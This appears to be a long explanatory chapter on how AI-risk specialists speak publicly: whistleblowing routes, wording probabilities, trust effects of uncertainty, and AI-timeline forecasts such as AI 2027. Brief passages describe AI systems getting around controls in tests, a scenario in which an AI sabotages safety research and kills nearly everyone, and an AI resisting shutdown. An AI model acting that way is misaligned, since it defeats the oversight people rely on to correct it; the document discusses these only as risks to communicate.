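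### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the researchers published a letter disputing this, and OpenAI responded the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

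OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the researchers had shared.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

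Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a clear rule and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the policy and the shared material, and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff in other departments. The researchers also warn that the episode has made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that concern doesn't depend on who is right. As long as staff don't know what the three did wrong, the safe course is to say less to everyone outside, including the evaluators whose work depends on them. METR is also not among the recipients SB 53 lists.

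### Choosing how to speak

An employee with a serious concern has five main routes, and can use more than one.

| Route | What it costs | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent | Little at first, though managers may ignore it or come to see the employee as difficult | Can change a decision before it takes effect, but tells the public nothing |
| Personal-capacity statement | Strained relations with the employer, and possibly the job | Shows what someone with inside knowledge believes, as Hubinger's reply did |
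| Joint letter | Less risk for each signatory, but milder wording, since everyone has to accept it | Shows that a concern is widespread and is harder to punish |
| Report to a regulator | Time and legal advice, with protection only inside the law's limits | Puts confidential evidence before someone with legal powers |
| Resignation | Salary, unvested shares, and any influence over later decisions | Shows conviction and allows freer criticism, though duties of confidentiality remain |

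The two most visible attempts of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon's resignation six weeks later, differed mainly in reach. "Pacing the Frontier" had over a thousand signatories and made a request specific enough for an official to act on, but it did not set off the surge of attention that the resignation did. Most resignations don't draw that much attention either. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February got about a million views. An employee who resigns expecting to repeat Coxon's success is likely to give up a job for a day of modest coverage.

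The order matters as well, because someone who resigns first loses access to the evidence and can no longer object from inside. Suppose an engineer tests new models for dangerous behaviour. Her company is about to publish a report saying it completed all its planned safety tests, but she knows her team ran only a quarter of them. She first asks her manager in writing for a correction, since the statement may be an honest mistake. If nothing happens, she uses the anonymous channel. If the company publishes the statement anyway, she consults a lawyer and reports it to the attorney general. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who do her kind of work.

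She can also speak in public without disclosing the test results. She might write, "I test AI models for a living and am speaking for myself. I think companies should finish their safety tests before they release a model, and I'd like the law to require it." This tells readers her opinion and why they should take it seriously, while the evidence stays with the attorney general.

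## Putting a probability into words and numbers

A specialist can say how likely a catastrophe is with a number or with a verbal probability, a word such as "likely" or "unlikely". According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), people overwhelmingly prefer verbal probabilities because they seem natural and because an exact figure can suggest more precision than the speaker has. But people often mean very different things by the same word, and they seldom notice.

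### A serious possibility

In March 1951 American intelligence officials sent policymakers an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. One said about 20%, another said 80%, and the rest fell in between.

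Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a table that gave five phrases probability ranges. "Almost certain" meant about 87 to 99%, "probable" 63 to 87%, "chances about even" 40 to 60%, "probably not" 20 to 40%, and "almost certainly not" about 2 to 12%. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. Kent treated "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms for "possible". By this rule, "AI could cause human extinction" means only that the probability is above zero and below 100%.

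Kent also discussed stacked hedges such as "we believe it is likely". If each half stood for 75%, the whole phrase would mean about 56% (0.75 × 0.75), which is almost never what the writer intends. He understood why writers find a bare "it is likely" too confident, but would have ruled that adding "we believe" doesn't change the odds given by "likely". A rule like this doesn't help with "I think it's plausible that AI might", because none of its three hedges has agreed odds.

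The table met resistance, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", liked phrases such as "may well" because these hint at odds that the evidence can't support. Kent considered this fudging, but he conceded their best argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss the intended meaning however carefully a writer chooses the word. Kent's colleague Wark surveyed intelligence terms in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

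### Two official scales

Large organisations have since adopted tables like Kent's. Climate scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) use the scale in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). British intelligence analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

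| IPCC term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
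| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |

The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". The British bands have gaps, and no term covers exactly 50%.

Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within 20 years. On the IPCC scale she can correctly call this "unlikely", which also covers a chance of one in a thousand. On the British scale she would call it "highly unlikely", and on Kent's table "almost certainly not". Most people would find any of these phrases reassuring, but few would accept a one in ten chance of dying if she put it that way.

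Kent wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet calling it "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than the writer intends. He thought the only way to avoid this was to use more words. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise remind authors that risk depends on the consequences as well as the probability. They prefer a numerical range to the terms in their own table when there is enough information to give one. They also suggest giving both sides of a probability, because people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

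### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as its authors mean them. They recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences, most taken directly from the panel's 2007 report. After each sentence, participants gave the probability they thought the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

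One group read the sentences with no guide. Another could click to open the IPCC's table at any time. A third saw the official range of numbers beside every term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

Without numbers in the text, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, a little below the official minimum of 90%, and a quarter of the participants took it to mean less than 70%. Readings were further off at the low end of the scale. "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" both had a median of 33%, although the IPCC uses "very unlikely" for 10% or less. The table on its own helped only slightly. For the four main terms, it raised the share of people whose lowest and highest values both fitted the guidelines from 6% to 14%. Printing the numbers beside the words worked better, and the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%. Even then, 41% of the best estimates lay outside the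 official bands, compared with 53% when the text had no numbers.

Double negatives may explain some of the confusion. Half of the sentences containing "unlikely" or "very unlikely" had one, such as a sentence saying that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Budescu and colleagues saw no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term. But *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011), which reanalysed the data, found that negative wording made readers' judgements worse.

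Budescu summarises a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, which found the same main result. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Putting numbers beside the words again improved understanding, and it made people's interpretations more similar across languages.

If people interpret statements about AI in the same way, vague words distort both sides of the debate. A sceptic who calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning 1%, may lead listeners to think the chance is about one in three. A pessimist who calls it "very likely", meaning 97%, will sound less sure than he is. This is consistent with Kent's footnote, because a listener might put "unlikely" at 33% when asked for a number but otherwise treat it as "no".

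### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Many experts worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,122 people, who each read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

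On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report was about 4.6 with or without the range, but 4.2 with the vague sentence. Across four such experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

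Van der Bles and colleagues then tested the idea on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the headline rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. In the earlier experiments, adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't reduce trust either, but it didn't make the numbers seem less certain.

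These experiments suggest that saying only "there's a lot of uncertainty" is a bad choice. They don't cleanly compare numbers with words, because the vague sentence also gave less information than the range, so they don't show that people would trust "about one in ten" more than "unlikely".

A larger replication by Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, had mostly similar results. It surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in both, though not by much. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, half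 the participants read a forecast of the coming week's deaths instead of a figure for the past week. They found the forecast more uncertain but trusted it just as much, and adding a range did not detectably lower trust. However, Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

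Admitting uncertainty may be harder when nobody can put limits on it. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues tested how Americans respond to uncertainty in forecasts of sea-level rise. Participants who read a best and a worst case along with the forecast trusted scientists more than those who read the forecast alone. Adding only a worst case did not raise trust. The gain also disappeared when the text added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. Specialists on AI risk usually have to make a similar admission. In this experiment the admission only cancelled a gain in trust, which is a small loss to accept for the sake of honesty.

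Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, looked for a pattern in 48 publications covering 68 experiments. They separated four kinds of uncertainty:

- Technical uncertainty is a range, a margin of error or a probability, such as a 65% chance.
- Deficient uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, as in "more research is needed".
- Scientific uncertainty is the general point that later discoveries may change any finding.
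- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence.

Consensus uncertainty, such as "my colleagues can't agree", caused most of the harm and never had a positive effect. Technical uncertainty, such as "I think there's a 10% chance", had positive effects or none. However, a newer meta-analysis of 43 articles, Guo, Liu and Chen's *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (2025), found that technical uncertainty made people's attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.15 standard deviations, without affecting credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, with null results in 23 of them.

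An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. Studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. Prior beliefs may explain part of the difference. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected uncertainty to reduce trust more among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. If so, a speaker who says the danger from AI is uncertain might lose standing with people who already fear it and gain standing with sceptics. However, in the experiment by van der Bles and colleagues on migration figures, people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they responded to a range.

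*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative fell, but less among people who had heard about the uncertainty at the start.

### How far these results apply to AI

The finding that people interpret the same likelihood word differently should apply best to AI risk, since it concerns ordinary language. Mastrandrea and colleagues note evidence that people also interpret such a word differently when the consequences seem more serious, so the size of the differences between readers may not be the same for AI risk.

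The findings on trust are a weaker guide for estimates of the chance of extinction. An unemployment figure comes from a survey with a known method, and its range follows from the sample size. Anyone could check the COVID-19 forecast a week later. An extinction estimate has no comparable method, and nobody making one has a record of past extinctions to point to. The unemployment range also describes an amount that somebody could in principle count, while "5 to 20%" is a range around a probability such as "a 10% chance", which is already a statement of uncertainty. Listeners may find such a range much harder to interpret, and they may focus on one end of it. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* cites research in which people considered the upper limit of a range the most reliable estimate.

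The source matters too. The BBC's readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7, and an employee of an AI company or a campaigner against one may not start with that much trust. The participants also read the texts without a presenter or an opponent disputing what they said. The experiments are a good reason to avoid vague hedges and a fair reason not to fear ranges, but they don't show that a number will win over an audience that distrusts the speaker.

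### Probability and the quality of the evidence

Two people can give the same probability on the strength of very different evidence. Imagine two bags of 100 marbles. Someone has counted the first bag and found 10 red marbles. The second bag has either 5 red marbles or 55, and the chance that it has 55 is one in ten. The probability of drawing a red marble from the second bag is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%,

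the same as for the first. Now draw one marble from each bag, and suppose both are red. After you put them back, the chance of another red from the first bag is still 10%. For the second bag it is now about 33%, because a red marble is much more likely to come from a bag with 55 of them.

An estimate of extinction risk resembles the second bag. It may be the best figure available and still change a lot after one surprising experiment. The UK government therefore has its analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability. They consider the information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Under this system, a specialist could report that extinction within 20 years is "highly unlikely" and that she has low confidence in this estimate.

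Dismissive statements usually confuse the strength of the evidence with the size of the probability. Weak evidence doesn't imply a small probability, because the right figure could be higher than the estimate as well as lower.

The IPCC is stricter about when to give a number. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. If scientists barely understand the processes involved, authors should describe the evidence and how far experts agree, without giving a number. Under this rule, a report on human extinction from AI would probably have to say "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability.

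This rule prevents a guess from looking like a measurement, and it is sensible for a panel that speaks for a whole science. It suits an individual witness less well, because legislators have to decide how much to spend on a risk whether or not anyone gives them a figure. When Kent's office said that something was impossible to estimate, officials replied that they would have to ask people who knew less. The office once supplied the tables officials wanted but feared that somebody would separate them from the written cautions, so it printed a note in red across the tables forbidding anyone to use them without the cautions. A speaker on television can't do that, so they have to give the caution in the same sentence as the number or in the next one.

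Telling people that evidence is weak can make them less willing to act on it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports online trials in Norway and the United States that compared ways of presenting the results of another study, on wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. Participants were less inclined to wear glasses if they learned how uncertain the evidence was. That is a reasonable response, and a speaker who wants to inform people has to accept it.

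### Why an honest estimate can sound arrogant

People who mistake a percentage for a measurement may feel misled when they learn it is a judgement. Extra digits make this worse, since "12.5%" implies a method that can tell 12.5% from 12%. Kent's first table had eleven grades of probability, and he dropped it partly because his evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions.

A speaker who gives a probability does better to round it, say upfront that it is a judgement, and give the main reason for it. Listeners may still disagree, but they can then argue with the reason rather than wonder where the number came from. Saying only "I could be wrong, of course" is less helpful because it applies to any claim and is a vague hedge like the ones that lowered trust in the experiments.

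### Building the sentence

A statement of risk needs six parts. Suppose a researcher is about to say on the radio, "Experts know that AI is going to wipe us out within a few years." This overstates her view. She thinks there is about a one in five chance of it by 2045 if companies carry on as they are. She can rewrite the sentence as follows.

1. Name the event. "Wipe us out" might mean that everyone dies or that people lose control of their future. She means that AI kills nearly everyone. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining events as precisely as possible, because otherwise people can disagree about a probability simply by picturing different things.

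2. Give a date. She replaces "within a few years" with "by 2045".

3. State the conditions. Her figure assumes that companies keep building more capable systems with today's safety methods. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they will, and almost no danger if they don't, so her overall estimate is 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. If she expects the condition to get lost in the retelling, she should use the overall figure.

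4. Give the number or range. She says "about one in five", adds the four in five chance that it doesn't happen, and gives the range she could defend, which is 10% to 35%.

5. Give the basis. The number is her own judgement. It rests on tests in which AI systems got around their controls, and on the lack of a proven way to control more capable ones. She drops "experts know", since many experts would give a different figure.

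6. Say what would change it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask intelligence analysts to look for indicators that would alter their uncertainty. For her, the most important one would be a control method that kept working as systems became more capable.

The new version might read, "If companies keep building more capable AI with today's safety methods, I think there's about a one in five chance that it kills nearly everyone by 2045, and a four in five chance that it doesn't. That's my judgement, not a measurement, and I could defend anything from 10% to 35%. My estimate is that high because AI systems already get around their controls in tests, and nobody has shown how to control more capable ones. If somebody did, I'd lower my estimate a lot."

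This takes about half a minute to say. If she has only ten seconds, she can keep the event, the date, the overall number and one reason: "My own rough estimate is a one in eight chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2045, because nobody has shown how to control systems much more capable than today's."

The same steps work for a sceptic. Suppose a computer science professor says, "There's no real evidence either way, so extinction isn't a serious possibility." He has inferred a negligible risk from weak evidence, and he has used "serious possibility", which Kent's colleagues took to mean anything from 20% to 80%. When asked for a figure, he puts the chance of extinction by 2045 at about one in a hundred.

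He might say, "Even if companies carry on as they are, I think the chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2045 is about one in a hundred. That's my judgement, and the evidence is thin, so the right figure could be several times higher. I put it low because I think people would notice a dangerous system and shut it down in time. I'd raise it if a system kept itself running for months while its developers were seriously trying to stop it."

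A speaker who doesn't believe any particular figure shouldn't say "fifty-fifty." Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The speaker can say instead: "I don't know how likely this is. I couldn't rule out one in a hundred or one in five, and I'd want to know more before calling it safe."

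## Saying when advanced AI may arrive, and correcting the forecast

People who hear that AI might cause a catastrophe usually ask when. A specialist can honestly give only probabilities spread over many years, but most listeners will remember a single year and hold the specialist to it.

### A spread of dates

Suppose that in December 2026 a journalist asks a forecaster when AI will match top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The forecaster has these probabilities in mind:

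| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
| 2030 | 10% | 47% |
| 2031 | 8% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

In this forecast the mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2031, because the running total is 47% at the end of 2030 and 55% a year later. The tail, the long run of later dates, holds nearly half the probability. Nobody can calculate an average date from the table, because part of the last row stands for "never".

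The forecaster could truthfully say any of the following:

- "The most likely year is 2028."
- "It will probably be here by the end of 2031."
- "There's a 45% chance that we won't have it within five years, if we ever do."

Someone who hears only the first sentence will expect the AI in about two years. The second suggests five years, and "probably" doesn't convey that 55% is only slightly better than even. The third makes the subject sound like a problem for later. A speaker with time for one sentence can give two dates and acknowledge that it may come much later or never: "I'd say one chance in four by the end of 2028 and slightly better than even by the end of 2031, but it could take decades or never happen."

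Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive tend to be lopsided, because it can't arrive before today but could be delayed by decades. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave an 80% chance of arrival between 2027 and some time after 2050. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" if AI hasn't arrived. He thinks a policymaker who heard Kokotajlo's forecast explained properly would conclude that AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord admits that this summary loses some information, but it loses less than a single figure such as "four years" does.

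### What *AI 2027* claimed

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a story about how superhuman AI might arrive (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than its researchers could without them. In 2027 the agents take over coding and then research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. China steals one of the models, which tightens the race. By the end of that year OpenBrain's AI is better than people at every intellectual task.

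A committee of company and government officials, having seen signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, then votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings. In one, the committee decides to carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control, although its engineers can't be sure at the time that they have succeeded.

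Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained the choice of date in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). When they began writing, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept the original dates because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story. All of them still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

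Writing a forecast as a story also affects what it predicts. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The most likely version of any single month contains no such event, but the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. A story that always takes the most likely next step will therefore have fewer surprises than real life. If most of the surprises it leaves out would cause delays, as a war or a strict new law might, its timeline will also be too fast.

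### How people read the title

The authors did state their uncertainty, writing that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than described. Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, and *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But far more people saw the scenario's title than the blog post's subtitle, and many took the title as a confident prediction. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

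In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists three kinds of mistake in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median, or with the output of a new model. Others attributed to Kokotajlo dates that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

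Comparing a mode with a median can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. The invented forecaster above has a mode of 2028 and a median of 2031. A journalist who printed the mode this year and the median next year would report a three-year delay, though the forecaster hadn't changed either number. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but by less than a reader would infer from the gap between the title and his new date.

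The journalists don't deserve all the blame. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected a later date. The AI Futures Project also concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so a reporter on a deadline would have struggled to compare median with median or mode with mode.

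Whether the title was a mistake depends on what one thinks it achieved. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks, and a vaguer title might have drawn fewer. Kokotajlo later said that only one of the titles he had favoured, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. The most likely year is a sensible setting for a story but a poor title, because it leaves out the 70 or 80% chance that the year is wrong.

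### Technical criticism of the forecast

The sharpest technical criticism concerned a trend in the background research. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs to do programming tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. One version of the *AI 2027* forecast allowed each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before, on the theory that long tasks eventually stop requiring new skills.

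Critics pointed out that this assumption does most of the work. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less. An unlimited number of doublings then fits into

5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. The starting point hardly matters either. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year requires about 11 doublings, which would take 34 months. If today's AI could manage only one-minute tasks, it would need about 17 doublings, but these would take only 42 months. Making current AI sixty times worse delays the result by eight months. With a constant five-month doubling time, the same change would delay it by two and a half years.

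The speeding-up may be real, but it is hard to confirm from a few years of data. The authors corrected errors in their model after publication, and in July 2025 Lifland changed his median forecast to a date two years later, partly because of those corrections. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that people strongly disagree about the shape of the trend, that their disagreement can produce vastly different dates, and that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. It therefore added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which reassured the authors somewhat. However, the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

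### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has published a history of its two main forecasters' median dates for the arrival of advanced AI. From January 2026, the dates refer to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | For Lifland, probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
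| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Results from the models published with *AI 2027* |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | For Lifland, a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

The last row comes from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier and opened with a reminder that the group had promised to revise "in both directions". The summer update moved them slightly earlier again. The changes since publication also look small beside the earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

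The group also checks the scenario against events. In April 2026 it judged that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and by the summer it put the figure at 70 to 90%. It counted the chapter on coding automation as a success. It also published its misses, which makes the successes easier to believe. The misses included the prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and the prediction of how prominent AI would become in opinion surveys.

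Even this careful record mixes forecasts of different things. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 concerns a "point of no return", the one for 2023 concerns AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, and the 2018 figure is a reconstruction from a forecast about 2040. The stated assumptions have also changed. Until mid-2026 the published materials implied that the forecasts allowed for the possibility that governments would slow AI down, though some of the authors had been assuming that nobody would. All of them now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Readers can trust the record's overall direction, but a one-year difference between entries means little.

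### How the milestone changes the date

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group, published in January 2024. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when they expected full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

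An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task could also do every occupation. The two dates should be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. Both definitions cover what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them, so the definitions don't explain the gap. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture a particular surgeon or teacher and think of everything the job involves. In an earlier survey, in 2016, AI Impacts also found that researchers give later dates when asked how likely an event is by a given year than when asked in which year the event will reach a given probability.

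These figures are now out of date, and Ord notes that the researchers' expected waits had already shortened by about 30% in the year before the 2023 survey. They still show how quoting "what AI researchers expect" can mislead. A speaker could have accurately cited the same survey for 2047 to sound urgent or for 2116 to sound calm.

Specialists also blur milestones. Ord writes about "transformative AI", and his examples are AI that could take over from humanity, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* replied that these could come years apart and would need three separate forecasts. The meanings of "short" and "long" have also shifted. According to Ord, people with short timelines before ChatGPT expected powerful AI in 10 to 20 years, as do many people who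 now say they have long timelines.

Two people can agree about the coming year's progress and still give dates for advanced AI that are decades apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as an example. They disagree less about how fast AI's test scores will rise than about how well those scores measure its progress towards doing everything people can. When two experts name different years, it is therefore worth asking both what they expect next year.

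### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In the last months of 2026, several well-known people gave dates for AI milestones, each for a different one. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level ability across a broad range of thinking, and that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether an AI could make a discovery like general relativity.

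The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He then recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He had also interviewed Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
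|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Human-level ability across a broad range of thinking | Two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same as Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
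| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |

Only Kokotajlo and Erdil gave probabilities for the same event by the same date. They agreed that their figures were not hugely different, and that either is high enough for governments to need a plan. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is for AI that thinks as well as people do, while Erdil's forecast of 2040 is for full automation. Both could be right, though a headline could present them as conflicting.

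Hassabis and Patel gave dates without probabilities, so a listener can't tell whether they mean 55% or 95%. Christiano's forecast has an event, a probability, a period and a condition. The interview's title, "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", kept the event and the period but replaced the probability with "could".

### When the year passes

Suppose the AI in the first example has not arrived by the end of 2028. The forecaster gave it a 25% chance of arriving by then, so the outcome with a 75% chance has occurred. Many people will still say that the forecaster was wrong.

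To see how much this should count against the forecaster, compare a sceptic who had given arrival by that date only a 2% chance, and so gave its absence 98%. The likelihood ratio, worked out as for the SB 1047 veto, is

0.75 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.77.

Someone who thought the forecaster and the sceptic equally likely to be right should now put the probability that the forecaster is right at about 43%, a modest drop from 50%. If the AI had arrived, the ratio would have been 0.25 ÷ 0.02, or 12.5, and that probability would have risen to 93%.

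The result is different for a speaker who simply announced, "It will be here by 2028." If listeners reasonably took this as 95% confidence, the forecast's failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.98, and their belief in that speaker should fall from 50% to about 5%. Even if both speakers had the same probabilities in mind, the one who stated them loses little credibility when the year passes, provided the audience remembers the statement.

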